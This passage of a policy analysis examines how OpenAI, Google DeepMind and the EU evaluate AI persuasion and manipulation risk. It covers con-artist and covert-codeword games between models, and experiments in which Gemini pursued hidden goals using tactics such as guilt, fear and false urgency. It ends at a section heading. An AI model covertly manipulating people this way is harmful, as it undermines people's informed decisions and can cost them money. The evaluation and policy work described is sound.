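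The voice study had more than 3,800 participants, all in US states without a competitive Senate race. GPT-4o's audio clips shifted participants' hypothetical party preferences 78% as much as human clips did, and its spoken conversations shifted them 65% as much as conversations with a person. A week later, the effects were close to zero, at 0.8% for the conversations and −0.72% for the clips.

OpenAI rated GPT-4o's voice persuasion low risk and its text persuasion just barely medium, using thresholds it had registered in advance. If OpenAI counted every win, however narrow, two equally persuasive writers would each win about 6 of 12 comparisons. GPT-4o won fewer, so it was probably somewhat less persuasive than the professionals. But the medium level required it only to match typical human writing, so the rating was reasonable. A model's overall rating was the highest of its four category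 scores, and GPT-4o scored low in the other three, so persuasion alone made it medium risk overall.

By early 2025, OpenAI was using tests that were easier to repeat for each new model. Its *o3 mini system card*, which covers a small model built for step-by-step reasoning, explains how they work.

The first uses ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with 4 million members where people post an opinion, such as that guests should take off their shoes by default, and invite others to argue against it. OpenAI collected posts along with persuasive human replies, and had its models write their own replies. Human evaluators read each post with one reply and graded the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. From 3,000 grades, OpenAI calculated the chance that a random reply from a model would outscore a random human one. That chance was roughly 80% to 90% for GPT-4o, o3-mini and o1 (an earlier reasoning model).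 OpenAI described this as the 80th to 90th percentile of humans and reserved "clear superhuman performance" for scores well above the 95th.

This test measures how persuasive an argument looks to a third party. The person who wrote the post never sees the model's reply, and an evaluator can be impressed by an argument for keeping shoes on without changing their own habits. The percentile is also a poor measure of the size of the advantage, because a small but consistent lead is enough to produce a high one. In a related test, people chose the more persuasive of two political social media posts by different models, and o1 beat GPT-4o only 53.3% of the time.

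The other two tests are games between models. In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and tries to get money from GPT-4o, which has instructions to imagine it has just received $100 and to use the money rationally. OpenAI ran 1,000 conversations for each model and recorded how often GPT-4o paid and how much. In MakeMeSay, a model has to get GPT-4o to say a secret codeword, such as "crate", without saying it first. The model wins only if GPT-4o also fails to guess the word afterwards.

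The table also includes results from OpenAI's *deep research system card*, which covers an agent that browses the web and writes reports, and from its GPT-4.5 system card (OpenAI, 2025).

| Model | MakeMePay: conversations with a payment | MakeMePay: share of all the money | MakeMeSay: wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, without safeguards | 79% | 9% | 73% |
| Deep research, without browsing | 36% | 21% | 24% |
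| GPT-4.5 | 57% | Less than 21% | 72% |

OpenAI reported that GPT-4.5 was the best model at MakeMeSay and at getting payments in MakeMePay. It was presumably comparing models with their safeguards on, since o3-mini without safeguards had scored slightly higher at MakeMeSay and much higher at getting payments. Safeguards also reduced the amount of money o3-mini took in MakeMePay, so a score in that game reflects both a model's willingness to play a con artist and its skill at doing so.

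The games come closer to measuring manipulation than the Reddit test. MakeMeSay in particular rewards covert influence, which is central to the philosophers' definition. But the target in both games is GPT-4o, and a tactic that works on a language model may fail on a person. The winning tactic was also not always sinister. GPT-4.5 got paid so often because it asked for only $2 or $3, as many charities do. It therefore collected less in total than deep research, which OpenAI's card ranks lower for number of payments.

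### What "medium" meant

OpenAI rated o3-mini medium because its writing was about as persuasive as people's but no better than the best human writers'. It also rated deep research medium, more because of the agent's practical limits than its skill. The agent wrote impressive arguments, but it was slow, used a lot of computing power and had low usage limits, so someone planning a mass campaign would probably choose a cheaper, faster and less wordy model. GPT-4.5 set records in the games but was also rated medium.

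The medium level ranged from the persuasiveness of an ordinary op-ed to just below that of a person who could change a whole country, and these tests probably couldn't have shown that a model had exceeded it. A national leader's influence depends partly on reputation, office and years of repetition, which grades for single Reddit replies don't measure. Reaching OpenAI's 95th-percentile mark would have shown only that a model wrote better than nearly everyone on the forum.

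The rules allowed the release of models rated medium, so these ratings did not block any releases, but they did have some effect on safeguards. In the o3-mini card, OpenAI cites medium ratings, including the one for persuasion, as a reason for strengthening its protections, and it describes live monitoring for influence operations and a new way of refusing political persuasion tasks. This fits poorly with its later explanation for abolishing the low and medium levels, that they "were not operationally involved" in its work.

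By February 2025, OpenAI was reconsidering how it tested persuasion. It explained in the system cards for deep research and GPT-4.5 that real-world risk also depends on how content is personalised, distributed at scale and presented to people over time. The influence operations it had detected often involved repeated exposure or emotional reliance. Personalisation made little difference in later UK experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, so it may matter less than OpenAI thought. Repeated exposure remains a gap in the evidence, because those experiments measured the effect of a single conversation.

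### The removal in April 2025

Seven weeks after the GPT-4.5 card, OpenAI published version 2 of the framework, without persuasion. To be a tracked category, a risk now had to meet five criteria:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could reach thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
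- **Net new:** existing tools, such as those of 2021, could not produce the outcome at that scale, at that cost or for that kind of attacker.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm immediately, or there is no feasible way to remedy it.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" and pointed to its definition of severe harm. It did not say which of the five criteria they failed to meet.

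Persuasion most likely failed the severity criterion. The main danger OpenAI had named at the high level was interference with elections, but the definition of severe harm is based on deaths, injuries and financial losses, so a stolen election counts only if it leads to one of those. OpenAI safety researcher Sandhini Agarwal told Axios, in *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*, that the framework's purpose was "to focus on catastrophic risks" and that it was only part of the company's safety work.

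Persuasion also looked hard to measure, given what OpenAI had written in February, but that can't be the whole explanation. Version 2 introduced Research Categories for capabilities that fail the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm, including ones that need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously. OpenAI put nuclear and radiological weapons in this group, partly because studying them fully requires classified information. If difficulty of measurement had been the only problem with persuasion, it should have gone there too. Its absence suggests that OpenAI did not expect persuasion to cause severe harm, or thought that others were better placed to deal with it.

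The case that persuasion fails the "net new" criterion is weaker. Although propaganda existed long before 2021, the criterion depends on whether someone could have achieved the same result at the same cost then, and OpenAI argued in 2023 that models would make skilled persuasion almost free.

The beta framework counted deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving away access or information) as forms of persuasion. Version 2 puts social engineering under a research category for models that act alone over long periods, and deception under one for models that undermine their own safeguards. Neither category covers a person using a model to write propaganda.

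For that kind of misuse, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) points to the Model Spec (the company's published rules for how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. Its examples were its work with C2PA, an industry group that sets standards for recording where digital content came from, and its support for state bills on the same subject in Florida and California.

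These controls address direction, since they depend on who is using the model and for what. But they set no level of persuasiveness at which OpenAI would have to hold a model back. Labeling content as AI-generated would also do little about persuasive chatbots. Everyone in the 2024 experiments on conspiracy beliefs by Costello, Pennycook and Rand knew they were talking to an AI, and many still changed their minds.

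### Was OpenAI right to drop it?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, made the most detailed case against the removal. He had considered persuasion one of the best features of the original framework because similar frameworks at other companies lacked it. By his reading, the only criterion that could exclude persuasion was "instantaneous or irremediable", which came from Meta. He saw some merit in the criterion, because there is less need to prepare in advance for a harm that people can deal with after it starts.

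Mowshowitz objects that persuasion can keep people from correcting the harm it does. People whom a model has persuaded may see nothing to correct, and may resist anyone who tries. A model at the critical level could presumably also convince people that it was below that level. Mowshowitz thinks this problem begins well below critical. He agrees that other teams and society at large can handle medium risks, but he doubts that society could cope with a model that can convince almost anyone of almost anything.

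The conspiracy experiments partly support OpenAI here. A single follow-up conversation more than reversed the false beliefs that GPT-4o had encouraged, so the harm was easy to remedy at that level of skill. But the researchers gave the correction to everyone they had misled. Mowshowitz worries about people who would never look for a correction, and the experiments can't show how many people would fall into that group.

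Much of the disagreement arises because people have different models in mind. OpenAI's reasoning fits the models of 2025, which wrote roughly as well as people and whose persuasive effects often faded. It fits the critical level badly, because a model that could control nation states could start a war, which would meet any definition of severe harm. A framework that sets thresholds in advance is supposed to cover models that don't exist yet. Mowshowitz therefore has the better argument on this point if persuasion can get that strong, though there is no good evidence yet that it can.

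*OpenAI updated its safety framework*, a *Fortune* article by Goldman and Kahn (2025), reported other reactions. Shyam Krishna, who leads research on AI policy at RAND Europe, described the change more than he criticized it. He thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its own usage rules, and called AI's persuasive abilities in politics "still a contested issue". Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings, objected that the decision ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous for children, for people who know little about AI, and in authoritarian states.

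Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies giving a risk lower priority just as their models approached it. OpenAI's own tests gave mixed support for the idea that its models were getting closer. Scores on the ChangeMyView test stayed in the same range from GPT-4o to deep research, while GPT-4.5 set records in the games. Better evidence came later from the UK experiments with people, in which the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was considerably more persuasive than the August 2024 version. OpenAI had therefore made one of its main models more persuasive a few weeks before it dropped the category, and none of the tests in its system cards would have measured the change.

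Stein-Perlman thought the removal "seems right". He was somewhat worried about models' ability to manipulate and deceive, but less about their ability to change people's views, which OpenAI had focused on. An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn agreed for practical reasons. He argued that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and is a more amorphous and ambivalent risk than chemical weapons or cyberattacks, so terms of service seemed a reasonable way to deal with it.

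Both defences are objections to how OpenAI had defined the category. If persuasion is mostly harmless and the real worry is manipulation, a company can track manipulation alone. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework tracked neither persuasion nor manipulation. Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025), which had no persuasion category, added a threshold for harmful manipulation.

### Harmful manipulation without tiers

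OpenAI brought manipulation back in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it uses to show how it complies with Californian law and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. The separate Preparedness Framework still leaves persuasion out. The new document recognises four systemic risks: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It defines the last as risks from "the strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democratic processes.

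Unlike the 2023 levels, this definition identifies a harmful kind of influence, so a chatbot that gave people accurate reasons to vaccinate would presumably fall outside it. But it includes no measure of how strong that influence is. OpenAI sets three tiers of capability for each of the other risks and none for manipulation, where it describes its approach as "exploratory" and leaves the matter for further research. That can't fully explain the missing tiers, because OpenAI set tiers for loss of control even though it calls most of them exploratory too.

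The missing tiers affect the decision to release a model. OpenAI decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable by reviewing the tiers for each systemic risk and adding a safety margin, but manipulation has no tiers to review. The company also acknowledges that it estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks but is still in the early stages of developing a way to assess manipulation.

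OpenAI's justification is that many manipulation risks, such as influence operations, "are best addressed through system level mitigations", for example monitoring after release, rather than by testing models beforehand. This argument has considerable merit, because an influence operation is a pattern of behaviour across accounts and over time, which no test of a single conversation will reveal. Monitoring can also provide information that a trial with volunteers can't, such as how many people are trying to misuse the model. It therefore helps to estimate *B* in the earlier formula, the number of bad users, while a persuasion test measures only *g*, the gain in their chance of success.

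A high test score might also exaggerate the danger, because people might not choose to have such long conversations outside a survey. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shares that doubt in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It still recommends monitoring future models for persuasion-related behaviour and continuing to evaluate them, because it expects persuasive ability to grow.

OpenAI's argument supports monitoring, but it doesn't show that tests are unnecessary, because a developer needs to know *g* to decide how good its monitoring must be. In the invented example, 100 bad users each do 500 units of harm when they succeed, and a new model raises their chance of success by 20 percentage points. If monitoring stops 90 of them, the remaining 10 do 0.2 × 10 × 500 = 1,000 units of added harm. If the next model raises the chance by 40 points instead, the same monitoring allows 2,000 units.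 OpenAI would then have to stop 95 of the 100 users to get back to 1,000, but without a test it would not know that it needed to.

Monitoring also begins only once people are using the model, and it covers only what the company can see. A propagandist can generate text in one place and publish it in another, and nobody can monitor a model that people have downloaded to their own computers. Tests can at least show a developer the risk before a release it can't take back, though they don't solve these problems either.

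The claim that tests before release are of little use was harder to defend in May 2026 than in April 2025, because the UK experiments had by then shown that a trial on people can detect differences even between versions of the same model. The conspiracy experiments have since shown that a test can also measure direction, if the model's safeguards are on. The result would show how much the model would help an influence operation, though not how many operations would follow a release.

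OpenAI appears not to have revised the manipulation passages by early December 2026. It has committed to publishing any material change to the document within 30 days, with a changelog, and to reassessing the whole document at least once a year, so a new tier should be easy to spot. Different dangers prompted the company's other rewriting in 2026. Constantin reported that OpenAI began revising the Preparedness Framework in August, when its Astra model was close to the critical level for hacking. By late September, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was also working on a framework for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about the risks of continuing to train a model.

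## Google DeepMind's harmful manipulation threshold and its test on 10,101 people

Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind has set a threshold for manipulation and tests its models against it. It introduced the threshold in September 2025 as one of its critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) described the new category as covering models so persuasive that they could change users' beliefs. The tests fit that description better than the official name, "harmful manipulation".

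The current wording is in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026). Google DeepMind still labels the manipulation level "exploratory" and warns that research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage and that the level may change substantially.

### What the threshold requires

A model reaches the threshold if its manipulative capabilities let it "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" as people interact with it, in high-stakes contexts that the company has identified. It must also be reasonable to expect "additional expected harm at severe scale" as a result. A test can settle some parts of this definition but not others:

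| Part of the definition | What a test can show | What is left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative capabilities | How often the model uses certain tactics | Which tactics are manipulative |
| Systematic and substantial change | How many people change their minds or act differently | How much change is substantial |
| Identified high-stakes contexts | The effect in each context tested | Which contexts to test |
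| Over the course of interactions | The effect of one conversation | The effect of months of conversations |
| Additional expected harm at severe scale | Very little | How many people would misuse the model, and how much damage they would do |

In the formula from the invented example, a trial with volunteers measures the gain *g*, while the number of bad users *B* and the harm *h* are forecasts. Unlike OpenAI's framework, Google DeepMind's gives no figure for "severe".

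The manipulation level is therefore a deliberate mixture of a capability threshold and a risk threshold. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains that the company changed its methods in 2025 to assess expected harm more directly, instead of looking mainly at capability alone. This is useful for a skill that can help or harm, because a model that is very good at persuading people to exercise would not reach the threshold. The drawback is that two experts could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model had reached it. Such a disagreement matters because, under the framework, Google DeepMind automatically treats the risk from a model below all the thresholds as acceptable.

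The reference to interactions with the model also narrows the threshold's scope. The threshold covers a chatbot that talks someone into a ruinous investment, but apparently not a model that writes propaganda for a person to post elsewhere. OpenAI's 2023 levels covered that kind of written content, and its 2026 definition of manipulation includes influence operations.

### Alert thresholds and stolen models

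Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level because a model could pass that level between rounds of testing. If a model stays under the alert threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next regular tests will reach the critical level. If a model crosses the threshold, experts assess how close the model is to the critical level and draw up a response plan, which usually means more safeguards. But if they judge the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level, the plan may include moving the alert threshold.

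In cybersecurity, for example, Gemini 3 Pro crossed the alert threshold by solving 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges. Google DeepMind then gave it 13 tougher challenges that simulated complete attacks. The model solved none from start to finish, and the company concluded that it was below the critical level. There is no comparable set of harder tasks for manipulation to test whether a model that crosses the alert threshold has also reached the critical level. The report also doesn't include the result that would trigger the manipulation alert, so outsiders can't tell how close a model came.

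The framework also recommends how securely developers should protect a model's weights at each capability level. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can remove its safeguards. For manipulation, Google DeepMind recommends "Security Level 2+", which builds on the second level of a scale from the research organisation RAND and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. Version 3.1 raised the recommendation to this level for manipulation, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The framework reserves its highest recommendation, Level 4, for models that could fully automate AI research.

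The company's two reasons for not setting a higher security level for manipulation are that the harm would develop relatively slowly and that society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. Stronger security would also slow innovation. The first reason resembles OpenAI's criterion that a harm must be instantaneous or irremediable, and has the same weakness. A campaign of lies can build slowly and still do damage that nobody can undo after polling day. The second reason depends on people noticing the manipulation and listening to those who correct it, which Mowshowitz doubted in OpenAI's case.

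The UK experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues provide a better argument for moderate security. In them, a small downloadable model became about as persuasive as a leading company's model. If that remains true, stealing Gemini would give a thief little additional persuasive power. This reasoning fits the framework, under which higher security has limited benefit when similar models are publicly available with weaker protection.

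### Nine experiments in three countries

The main evidence about the threshold comes from *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of Gemini 3 Pro. Its nine experiments covered three domains (public policy, finance and health) in each of three countries, with 3,749 participants in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India.

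The researchers randomly assigned about a third of the participants to each of three conditions:

- **Told to manipulate:** Gemini had a hidden goal, such as making the person favour a certain fund, and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.
- **Covert goal only:** Gemini had the hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. The researchers told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.
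- **Cards:** participants didn't talk to an AI, and instead turned over cards with short arguments that favoured one side.

The two AI conditions represent different kinds of misuse, one in which someone gives a chatbot openly manipulative instructions and one in which they give it only a goal that looks innocent. Each conversation lasted at least five exchanges.

Participants rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers counted a belief as strengthened if the person started out neutral or on the model's side and moved at least half of the remaining distance towards that end, such as from 60 to 80. They counted a belief as flipped if the person started on the other side and crossed the midpoint. These simple measures are an imperfect guide to whether a change was "substantial", because moving from 49 to 51 counts as a flip while moving from 10 to 49 doesn't count at all.

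To find out whether people would act on their views, the researchers gave them two further choices:

| Domain | What participants judged | Choice without money | Choice with money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | One of three national policies, such as high-speed rail in the UK | Sign a petition | Donate part of a bonus to a campaign group |
| Finance | How to divide $1,000 between a stable fund and a risky one | Talk to a financial adviser | Invest an extra bonus according to that division |
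| Health | Which of two supplements to take, where the stronger had more drawbacks | Talk to a health adviser | Give up part of a bonus for a trial supply |

The participants thought they were risking real money, but the campaign groups, funds and supplements were invented. In the finance and health experiments, they also believed they were testing a new AI platform. This makes the study closer to covert manipulation than the election experiments were, because people in those knew the AI would try to persuade them. The researchers explained the deception afterwards with a video, a text and a compulsory quiz.

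### Strong effects in finance, weak ones in health

The table gives the share of participants who showed each outcome. The belief rows include only people whose starting view made that outcome possible.

| Outcome | Told to manipulate | Covert goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public policy:** belief strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Belief flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Signed petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
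| Donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| **Finance:** belief strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Belief flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Asked for advice | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Invested bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| **Health:** belief strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Belief flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Asked for advice | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Gave up bonus for trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

In public policy, both AI conditions changed people's beliefs and led them to sign a petition more often than the cards did, but the difference in donations could have been due to chance. The largest effects were in finance, where talking to Gemini also made people more willing to invest their bonus. In health, neither AI condition detectably changed what people did. When Gemini tried to influence people without being instructed to manipulate them, they were less likely to strengthen their belief than people who had only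 read the cards.

Akbulut and colleagues report these effects mainly as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who showed it divided by the number who didn't. The odds ratio is the odds in an AI condition divided by the odds with the cards, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. For strengthened beliefs in finance, the odds were 316 to 328 when Gemini was instructed to manipulate and 99 to 489 with the cards, a ratio of 4.76. The corresponding ratio in health was 1.04.

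The contrast depends heavily on the cards. Gemini strengthened the beliefs of 59% of eligible people in health and 49% in finance, but the finance ratio is higher because the finance cards strengthened so few people's beliefs. The researchers wrote the finance cards as short notes from analysts and the health cards as reviews from an invented focus group, including one from a user who was "out cold in 15 minutes". Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the health reviews may have been more appealing. They also suggest that Gemini's built-in safeguards on health made it stick closely to the information it had been given, and participants did find it more repetitive and less knowledgeable there.

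The framework defines "additional" harm relative to a world without generative AI, so a comparison with something other than AI is the right kind of test. But a fraudster without AI would probably phone the victim or hire someone who could, and six cards are a weak substitute for a skilled human. A comparison group that talked to paid human persuaders, as in the earlier quiz experiments, would give a better estimate of what AI adds.

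Results in India also differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while UK and US results differed from each other in only five. Indian participants were more likely to act on their views in public policy and health, though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen their beliefs about policy and to donate.

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that test results from one region may not hold in another. That is sensible, but the comparisons between countries are weak evidence about manipulation because they combine the AI conditions with the cards. If Indians are generally more willing to sign petitions, the difference would appear even if Gemini had no effect on anyone. The policy questions also differed, covering farm subsidies in India and public broadcasting in the US.

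### More manipulation, similar results

Akbulut and colleagues separately measured propensity, meaning how often Gemini tried to manipulate people. They looked for eight tactics:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- turning people against another group
- making them doubt the sources around them
- making them doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency

Another AI model read every reply from the public policy experiments and marked any that used at least one of these.

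Gemini used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when given only a covert goal, but the two conditions had similar effects on people. The share who flipped their view of a policy differed by at most about four percentage points between the conditions, and the share who strengthened their view differed by one point. Neither difference was statistically significant.

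Some tactics may have been counterproductive. People changed their beliefs less often in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it attacked another group or cast doubt on their sources. These correlations are only suggestive. The researchers did not correct them for the number of tests they ran, and revised them after finding an error in how they had filtered the data. Gemini may also have appealed to fear because a person was already resisting.

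The counts are uncertain. The AI judge was 95% accurate on clear examples, but it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time on a set of difficult cases. The human raters didn't provide a firm standard either. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, experts' agreement was 0.15 with the AI judge and −0.05 with ordinary people. People often disagree about whether a particular sentence is an example of guilt-tripping or exaggerated fear, even though both are easy to define in general terms.

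The finding that propensity doesn't predict efficacy also comes from one domain, because the researchers counted tactics only in public policy. In the other two, the instruction to manipulate sometimes did matter:

| Domain | Extra beliefs strengthened | Extra beliefs flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 1 point | 3–4 points |
| Finance | 7 points | 3 points |
| Health | 9 points | 14 points |

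These are the differences between the condition told to manipulate and the condition with only a covert goal. Both health results and the 7-point result in finance are statistically significant. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's summary of the study, King (2026) says the AI was least effective at harmfully manipulating people about health. That is true of its total effect compared with the cards. But telling the AI to manipulate added the most in health, which could mean that manipulation itself works best there.

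A less worrying explanation is that the instructions to manipulate may just have made a dull conversation livelier, because participants in the health experiments also rated Gemini as more knowledgeable and helpful when it had those instructions. Counting the tactics in the health conversations would help show which explanation is right.

### Persuasion measured under the name of manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues call their main measure "persuasive efficacy" because it records whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour, whatever combination of honest argument and manipulation caused the change. They follow El-Sayed and colleagues in defining manipulation by its process, so this measure can't show how much manipulation took place.

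In the covert-goal condition on public policy, 91% of Gemini's replies used none of the eight tactics, yet people changed their minds almost as often as when it was instructed to manipulate them. Much of the measured effect may therefore have been ordinary persuasion. Some of it could have been manipulation that the list doesn't cover, such as choosing true facts that give a false impression, as GPT-4o did in the conspiracy experiments. Hiding the goal is itself dishonest, and some philosophers would count it as manipulation even if every argument were sound.

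Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation always causes process harm, and they use the number of tactics as a proxy for it. They use persuasive efficacy as a proxy for outcome harm, which occurs only if the manipulation works and the new belief or action is bad for the person.

The second proxy, persuasive efficacy, doesn't measure harm. The researchers randomly chose which side Gemini would argue for, so it promoted both the stable fund and the risky one, and argued both for and against each policy. None of these outcomes was clearly bad for the participant, and ethics rules would have prevented the researchers from causing serious harm anyway. Much like OpenAI's persuasion tests, the proxy measures a skill that can be used to help or harm people. A task with right and wrong answers would better distinguish the two uses. In the conspiracy experiments, for example, Gemini 3 Pro changed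 people's beliefs more when debunking a theory than when promoting one.

Google DeepMind focuses mainly on efficacy and outcome harms when deciding whether a model has reached the threshold because, it says, the framework is concerned with capabilities. Oddly, a scrupulously honest model could therefore set off the alert by being very convincing. A model that constantly manipulated people might not set it off if it did so no more successfully than its predecessors.

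There is still a good case for judging outcomes rather than tactics. The framework is about severe harm, and someone misled by an AI into losing their savings is harmed just as much if the AI never appealed to guilt. A rule based on tactics would also miss a model that frightened voters with true but unrepresentative stories. But if outcomes are what matter, the word "manipulative" adds almost nothing to the test, and the forecast of harm is the only part of the threshold that separates a dangerous model from a useful one.

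Google DeepMind could measure manipulation more directly while still focusing on outcomes. It could give two models the same goal, instructing one to manipulate and the other to argue openly and honestly. The difference in outcomes would be a fair estimate of what manipulation adds. The existing experiments come close, but in their second condition the goal was kept secret.

The study also didn't test voice or video, repeated conversations, campaigns aimed at whole groups, or companionship and romance, where people may be more vulnerable. King writes that the company plans to study audio, video, images and AI agents, and is looking for ethical ways to test deeply held personal beliefs.

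### The verdicts on Gemini

Google DeepMind had already used an early version of this method to assess Gemini 3 Pro before releasing it in November 2025. The company recruited 610 people in the UK. Of these, 421 talked to an AI that had instructions to persuade them and a set of manipulative tactics it could use, and the other 189 read cards. As in the later public policy experiments, participants could sign a petition or donate to a cause.

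On most measures, Gemini 3 Pro changed people's views and behaviour more than the cards did. The company found no statistically significant difference between Gemini 3 Pro and the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the results did not come near the alert threshold. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than the earlier model, even in simulated conversations where it was told only to help someone reach a decision. The company saw no evidence that this made it more effective, so the increase didn't affect the verdict. Outside testers also sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy, and found a low rate of overtly harmful answers.

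The comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro offers limited reassurance because its samples were small. Even if each of the two models had talked to 421 people, which is a generous assumption, each belief measure would apply to only about half of them, or 210 per model. Samples of that size have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 14 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a smaller improvement. For this reason, Vaccaro and colleagues warn against treating "no significant difference" as evidence of safety.

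The previous model is also the wrong baseline for this threshold, which concerns harm beyond what people could do without generative AI. Comparing each model with the previous one allows the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum described for biology, since small gains could add up without any one being statistically significant. Google DeepMind limits this problem by also comparing each model with the cards.

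The next verdict, in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026), used that fixed baseline. The card reports a highest odds ratio of 3.6 for belief change compared with the non-AI baseline, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and below the alert threshold.

But a month later, Akbulut and colleagues reported the ratio of 4.76 for Gemini 3 Pro in finance, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.65 to 6.21. The weak finance cards explain some of the gap, and because the alert threshold is unpublished, nobody outside the company can tell whether 4.76 would have crossed it. However, the researchers also concluded that results in one domain or country don't predict results in another. By that standard, a test of British people's views on public issues was too narrow to support a general verdict on Gemini 3 Pro.

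Google DeepMind has since expanded its assessment. The company first offered Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September (Mills, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, 2026). The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google DeepMind, 2026) devotes about 14 pages to manipulation, up from about three for Gemini 3 Pro, and includes a section on independent testing. Its chapter on misuse safeguards has sections on cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction but none on manipulation. If a model reached the critical level, the company could release it only after reducing the risk to an acceptable level, so it would need evidence about its manipulation safeguards.

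In late October, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced a model in *Gemini 4 Carbon* that he described as Google's strongest, with particular strengths in cybersecurity and long tasks. Google DeepMind fully assesses each new model before its first release outside the company. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version has meaningful new capabilities or much better performance, and if the improvement could undermine the company's reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

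To decide this, it looks at factors such as the model's size and general benchmark scores, and it may also run lighter versions of its safety tests. Size and benchmark scores could easily miss a change like the one in the UK experiments, where a newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than an older one of probably the same size.

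## The European Code of Practice and the manipulation tiers companies have written

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative practices. The EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers who sign it to assess harmful manipulation as a risk of their most advanced models and to define tiers of capability for it. Several large developers had added manipulation to their frameworks by July 2026, but OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI did so without specifying a level at which a model would need stronger safeguards.

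### A ban on practices and a duty to assess models

Article 5 prohibits a manipulative practice only if it meets three conditions. The AI system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Those techniques must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to make a decision they otherwise would not have made. That decision must cause significant harm to someone, or be reasonably likely to. A separate clause bans systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely.

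These conditions cover both the process and the outcome of persuasion, so they separate harmful from helpful influence better than any company's threshold does. A chatbot that gives accurate reasons to vaccinate falls outside the ban because it uses no manipulative technique. An AI fitness coach that shames a client into better health probably falls outside it too, because the client comes to no significant harm. But a regulator can apply the conditions only to a particular practice, knowing who is using the system, how, and with what likely result. A developer can't use them to decide whether a new model is too persuasive to release.

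The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is meant to help with that earlier decision. Its safety chapter concerns only the few companies whose models fall under the AI Act's rules on systemic risks, which are roughly those that could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. Signing is voluntary. The Code guides companies in showing that they comply with the Act, but following it is not conclusive evidence that they do.

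Signatories of the Code must assess harmful manipulation, even if they consider it minor. It is one of four risks they must always include, along with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and cyber offence, according to *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), part of a review by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

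The two sets of rules also have different timetables. The ban in Article 5 has applied since 2 February 2025, and since August 2025 companies that breach it have faced fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act's duties for developers of the most advanced models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. By early December 2026, the Commission had therefore been able to penalise a weak or missing assessment for only about four months.

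### Whether the Code's definition separates harm from help

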